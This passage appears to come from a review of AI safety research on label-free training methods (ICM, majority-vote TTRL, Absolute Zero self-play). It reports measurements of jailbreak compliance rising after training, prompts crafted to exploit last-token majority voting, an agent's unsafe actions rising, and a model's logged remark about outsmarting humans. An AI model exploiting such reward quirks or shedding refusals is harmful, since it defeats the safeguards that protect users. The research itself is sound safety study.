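ICM fails when the model does not already associate the task with the intended concept. In one experiment, the poem labelled "better" in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and ICM's accuracy was no higher than guessing.

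### Agreement on the wrong thing

The poem test is a mild failure, because the labels were useless but weren't biased towards any particular answer. A worse failure occurs when the model's answers agree on something false. A majority vote can't detect the population-majority bias that Wang and colleagues describe, so it rewards a popular myth just as it would the truth. The same problem applies to values, since a vote can reinforce either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

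*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for more optimism. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its behaviour across many situations. Preferring coherent behaviour is then like preferring a simple explanation, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. The paper argues that this measure has the best worst-case guarantee of those available. But the guarantee depends on how well the model matches the process that produces the right answers, and a model trained on human text may match a common human error very well. The paper also describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised, even though the coherence step uses no labels.

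Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the pessimistic argument in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They suspected that earlier results looked good partly because of convenient datasets, in which truth was the most noticeable difference between the claims, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that lacked these properties and tried several methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some used prompts, and others used probes, which read a true-or-false signal from a model's internal activations.

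In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The opinion seems to have had a larger effect because the methods pick up whichever feature stands out most to the model, and an opinion stands out more than punctuation.

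Another test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, all but one type of method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions as on arithmetic.

The third problem was imbalance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, methods that learned from them had at most a 75% chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one. A probe trained on labelled examples of an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% on the 70B model but only 67% on the 8B model. Training on simple labelled examples from an unrelated subject can apparently work better than training on a large unlabelled dataset from the relevant one.

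These results apply to ICM only indirectly, because Canavan and colleagues instead used a prompting method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found similarly accurate. They also didn't test any fine-tuning. They warn more generally that such methods can fail without anyone noticing. If people use one to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways no human would notice, they have no correct answers to check it against.

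### Majority voting on harmful and ordinary requests

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured what majority voting does to refusals. They trained five small instruction-tuned models with TTRL on AMC problems, either alone or mixed with other prompts. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training:

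| Model | Before | Mathematics only | With harmful requests | With ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Training on mathematics alone changed little. Adding harmful requests made most models refuse more often, because refusals were already common and the vote reinforced them. More worryingly, adding just 50 harmless everyday requests raised the rate of harmful answers in all five models, by 2 to 16 points (last column). Khattar and colleagues think that rewarding the models for following instructions also made them more likely to follow harmful ones.

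They summarize their findings as TTRL amplifying whatever behaviour dominates, but their results with another set of jailbreaks don't quite fit this. Three models started out giving harmful answers to these prompts most of the time. Training on the prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 82% to 94% in one model, but lowered it from 90% to 88% in another and from 74% to zero in the third.

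This probably happens because the program counts votes by comparing only the last token of each response. Suppose six of eight responses comply and end in six different words, while two refuse and both end in "that". The refusals win because their ending gets two votes and every other ending gets one, although most responses were harmful. Training amplifies the most common ending, and refusals tend to end alike.

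The apparent gain in safety came with a loss of accuracy on AMC problems, which was 1.5 to 14 points lower than with ordinary TTRL when harmful requests were added. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to zero with one set of prompts, and Llama-3.2-1B often output that a problem was a classic whose answer was 0. The runs had no KL penalty, and these failures look like the collapse seen in other majority-vote runs. A model that has collapsed into stock phrases will naturally give fewer harmful answers.

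Prompts designed to exploit the vote did more damage. In one experiment, they raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from about 1% to 45% and cut its AMC accuracy to 3.3%. In another experiment, which used a different source of prompts, the increase in harmful answers faded after 100 steps.

### Safety after self-play

Absolute Zero gets its rewards from running code, so it avoids the problem of a mistaken vote. Its models still became less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four of them before and after self-play. The first three columns of results show the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model considered safe, and the last shows how often the model refused to write malicious code:

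| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5% | 59.0 → 56.3% | 75.4 → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0% | 70.3 → 58.7% | 78.2 → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5% | 70.0 → 59.3% | 82.1 → 72.7% | 31.3 → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8% | 55.3 → 45.0% | 73.4 → 67.7% | 32.5 → 5.0% |

All 14 comparisons showed a decline, and SALAD-Bench has over 21,000 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. Some of the decline on the first three tests might reflect greater competence, since a model that tries to help with something harmful and fails can count as safe. That can't explain the drop in the last column, which counts refusals and shows the 7B coding model going from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

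The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, and it happened even though the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the 7B general model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

It is less clear that self-play is the cause. Shao and colleagues compare each model only with its own earlier version, not with a model trained for as long on labelled programming problems. Further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. The starting models were base models, which had little safety training to lose.

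The same study tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks chosen in response to its failures. Its rate of unsafe actions in risky situations rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tasks.

These measurements are much stronger evidence than the best-known safety incident in this field. At step 132 of an Absolute Zero run, Llama-3.1-8B was writing a programming problem and wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several such passages, but not how often they occurred or whether the model's behaviour changed. The instructions had asked for a problem hard enough to serve as an IQ test for a "test subject", so the passage may be just an odd paraphrase of the assignment.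 It isn't evidence that self-play gave the model a hostile goal, though it is a good reason to read the logs.

### The choices people still make

Those instructions are one of many human decisions in a system described as using "zero data". Besides filtering the proposed programs, Zhao and colleagues told the proposer to avoid dates and file access and to write programs that finish within ten seconds. These rules keep the problems checkable and protect the computer that runs the programs. None of them rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that self-play did nothing to preserve refusals.

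ICM similarly depends on human wording. For the assistant, people chose which pairs of outputs to compare and the claim to be judged, that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended. That checking may be difficult, because it requires judging the behaviour that the method is supposed to supervise.

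Even minor technical choices, such as how the code extracts answers, can affect how a model learns to treat harmful requests. Training made Qwen2.5-0.5B more likely to refuse jailbreaks and less accurate in mathematics, but neither happened when Khattar and colleagues gave no reward for answers that weren't numbers. This filter failed against the specially designed prompts.

People also decide when to stop training. Mathematics scores wouldn't have revealed Absolute Zero's safety problem, because they rose as safety declined. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before each self-made update takes effect and keeping earlier versions to return to. These tests need prompts and standards from outside the training loop, so some human supervision shifts from providing the reward to checking safety.

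Yang and colleagues rank training systems on a five-level scale by how much people must keep supplying during learning. They note that a higher level doesn't mean a more reliable or better aligned system. They recommend testing the reward separately from the model, because the two can adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stalls or declines.
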